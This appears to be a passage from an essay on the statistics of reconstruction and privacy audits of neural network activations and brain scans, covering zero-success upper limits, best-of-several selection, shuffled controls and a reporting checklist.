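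| Successes | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 of 24 | 11.7% |
| 0 of 48 | 6.05% |
| 0 of 299 | 1.0% |

The first two rows cover the access codes that Zhou and colleagues failed to recover from vision-language models in their smaller and larger experiments. Lowering the limit to 1% would have taken about 300 codes. For a quick estimate, 3/n is close enough and gives 12.5% for 24 trials and 6.25% for 48.

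After the fix, the auditor's sampler had 2 matches out of 200 instead of zero. The same method gives an upper limit of 3.1%, the match rate at which two or fewer matches would happen 5% of the time. About 1% would match by accident, so the sampler could really be working for up to about 2% of people, or some 20,000 people in an app with a million users.

The limit applies only to the method tried. A broken decoder that always returns a blank picture would also score 0 of 300, and the formula would give it a limit of 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical reviewers to ask, when a trial reports no side effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In the invented audit, the sampler's low count can't be used to judge the probe, which did better on the same activations, or attacks that don't exist yet.

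The formula also assumes independent trials, but 300 reconstructions of the same ten people are not independent. The FIDO Alliance's rules are rather lenient about independence. When a system makes no false accepts, the rules count every pair among 245 people as a trial, giving 29,890 trials, although each person appears in 244 of them.

### Choosing the best of several pictures

The auditor's sampler made one picture per person. Suppose that it had instead made ten, and that someone who had seen the photograph had picked the best likeness by eye. If each picture has a 1% chance of matching by accident, and the ten chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them matches is

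1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

Among 200 people, that is about 19 accidental matches, more than the 18 the audit found with real activations. The calculation assumes that the person choosing always picks the picture the recogniser would accept. A real person would sometimes miss it, so activations that contain nothing about identity would give somewhere between 2 and 19 matches. With 69 pictures per person, the chance of at least one accidental match reaches 50%.

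Making several reconstructions and keeping the best is fine as long as the shuffled activations go through the same selection. If choosing the best of ten gave 40 matches with the real activations and 17 with the shuffled ones, the difference would still be good evidence that the layer encodes identity. Without the shuffled control, the 40 matches would be much harder to interpret.

Choosing which people to show can be just as misleading. Before the fix, the auditor could have filled a figure with six of the 18 matching faces and made the method look nearly perfect. A figure showing six people drawn at random would have had a 56% chance of including no match.

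Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in the brain-scan study they reanalysed. Its main figures showed reconstructions for only one participant, and those for the others, in the supplement, looked noticeably worse. When the team ran the published code on targets the paper had not shown, the results were poorer even for the featured participant. Repeated runs on the same data produced visibly different pictures, and none of the team's attempts consistently matched the quality of the published examples.

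This doesn't prove that the original researchers picked the best runs, and the critics present that only as a possibility. The critics also have a stake, because they maintain an implementation of the older method that the researchers said they had improved on. In their reanalysis, the critics ran the method once per target, except when studying how much the runs varied.

### What each finding permits

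The first six rows of the table apply to the invented audit and its variations. The last two cover evidence the auditor didn't collect about whether the network uses identity and whether identity is absent.

| Finding | Strongest conclusion | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 200 reconstructions match, against 3 from shuffled activations | Identity is present, and this method can turn it into a matching face for some people | "Only 9% of users are at risk" |
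| The probe matches 62 of 200 people at a 1% false accept rate | The layer contains much more identity information than the reconstructions showed | "The classifier uses identity to estimate age" |
| 2 of 200 reconstructions match, the same as from shuffled activations | This method no longer beats chance here, and its match rate is probably below 3.1% | "The layer has lost identity" |
| The retrained probe still matches 9 of 200 people | Some identity information remains, provided that the 1% false accept rate holds | "The fix did nothing" |
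| A method succeeds in 0 of 48 trials | Its success rate is below about 6%, at 95% confidence | "Nobody can recover the content" |
| One picture, chosen from several, looks like the person | The method can produce such a picture | "The layer encodes this person's face" |
| Erasing identity changes the age estimates more than erasing random directions does | The network uses something that the erasure removed | "The network recognises people before it estimates their age" |
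| A calculation from the added noise or the message length leaves less than 0.01 bits about identity | No method can do much better than guessing on average, if the system works as assumed | "No individual user can ever be identified" |

### What a published reconstruction should report

Few published reconstructions come with enough information to support a conclusion of this kind. Zhang and colleagues proposed a ten-item checklist for reconstructing imagined pictures from brain activity and tried it on ten studies. None reported every item in a form that readers could check. Only one fully reported a control with uninformative signals, and none reported whether the generator could reproduce an image from its true features. They scored the studies in a single pass and added six of the items along the way, so the results give only a rough picture of current practice.

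For a reconstruction from an image network, a reader needs at least the following:

- the exact layer and network, and whether the claim is that the content is present, absent or used
- which people or images the method trained on, which ones set the threshold, and which ones were in the test
- everything the method received besides the activations, such as a text prompt
- how many pictures the method made per input, how the researchers chose among them, and some examples drawn at random
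- the recogniser that judged the matches, its false accept rate, and the number of false accepts it made on the test people
- the result with shuffled or swapped activations, after the same selection
- how closely the reconstruction's activations match the target's
- the result of a probe trained on the same activations
- for a failed reconstruction, the number of independent trials and the upper limit on the success rate
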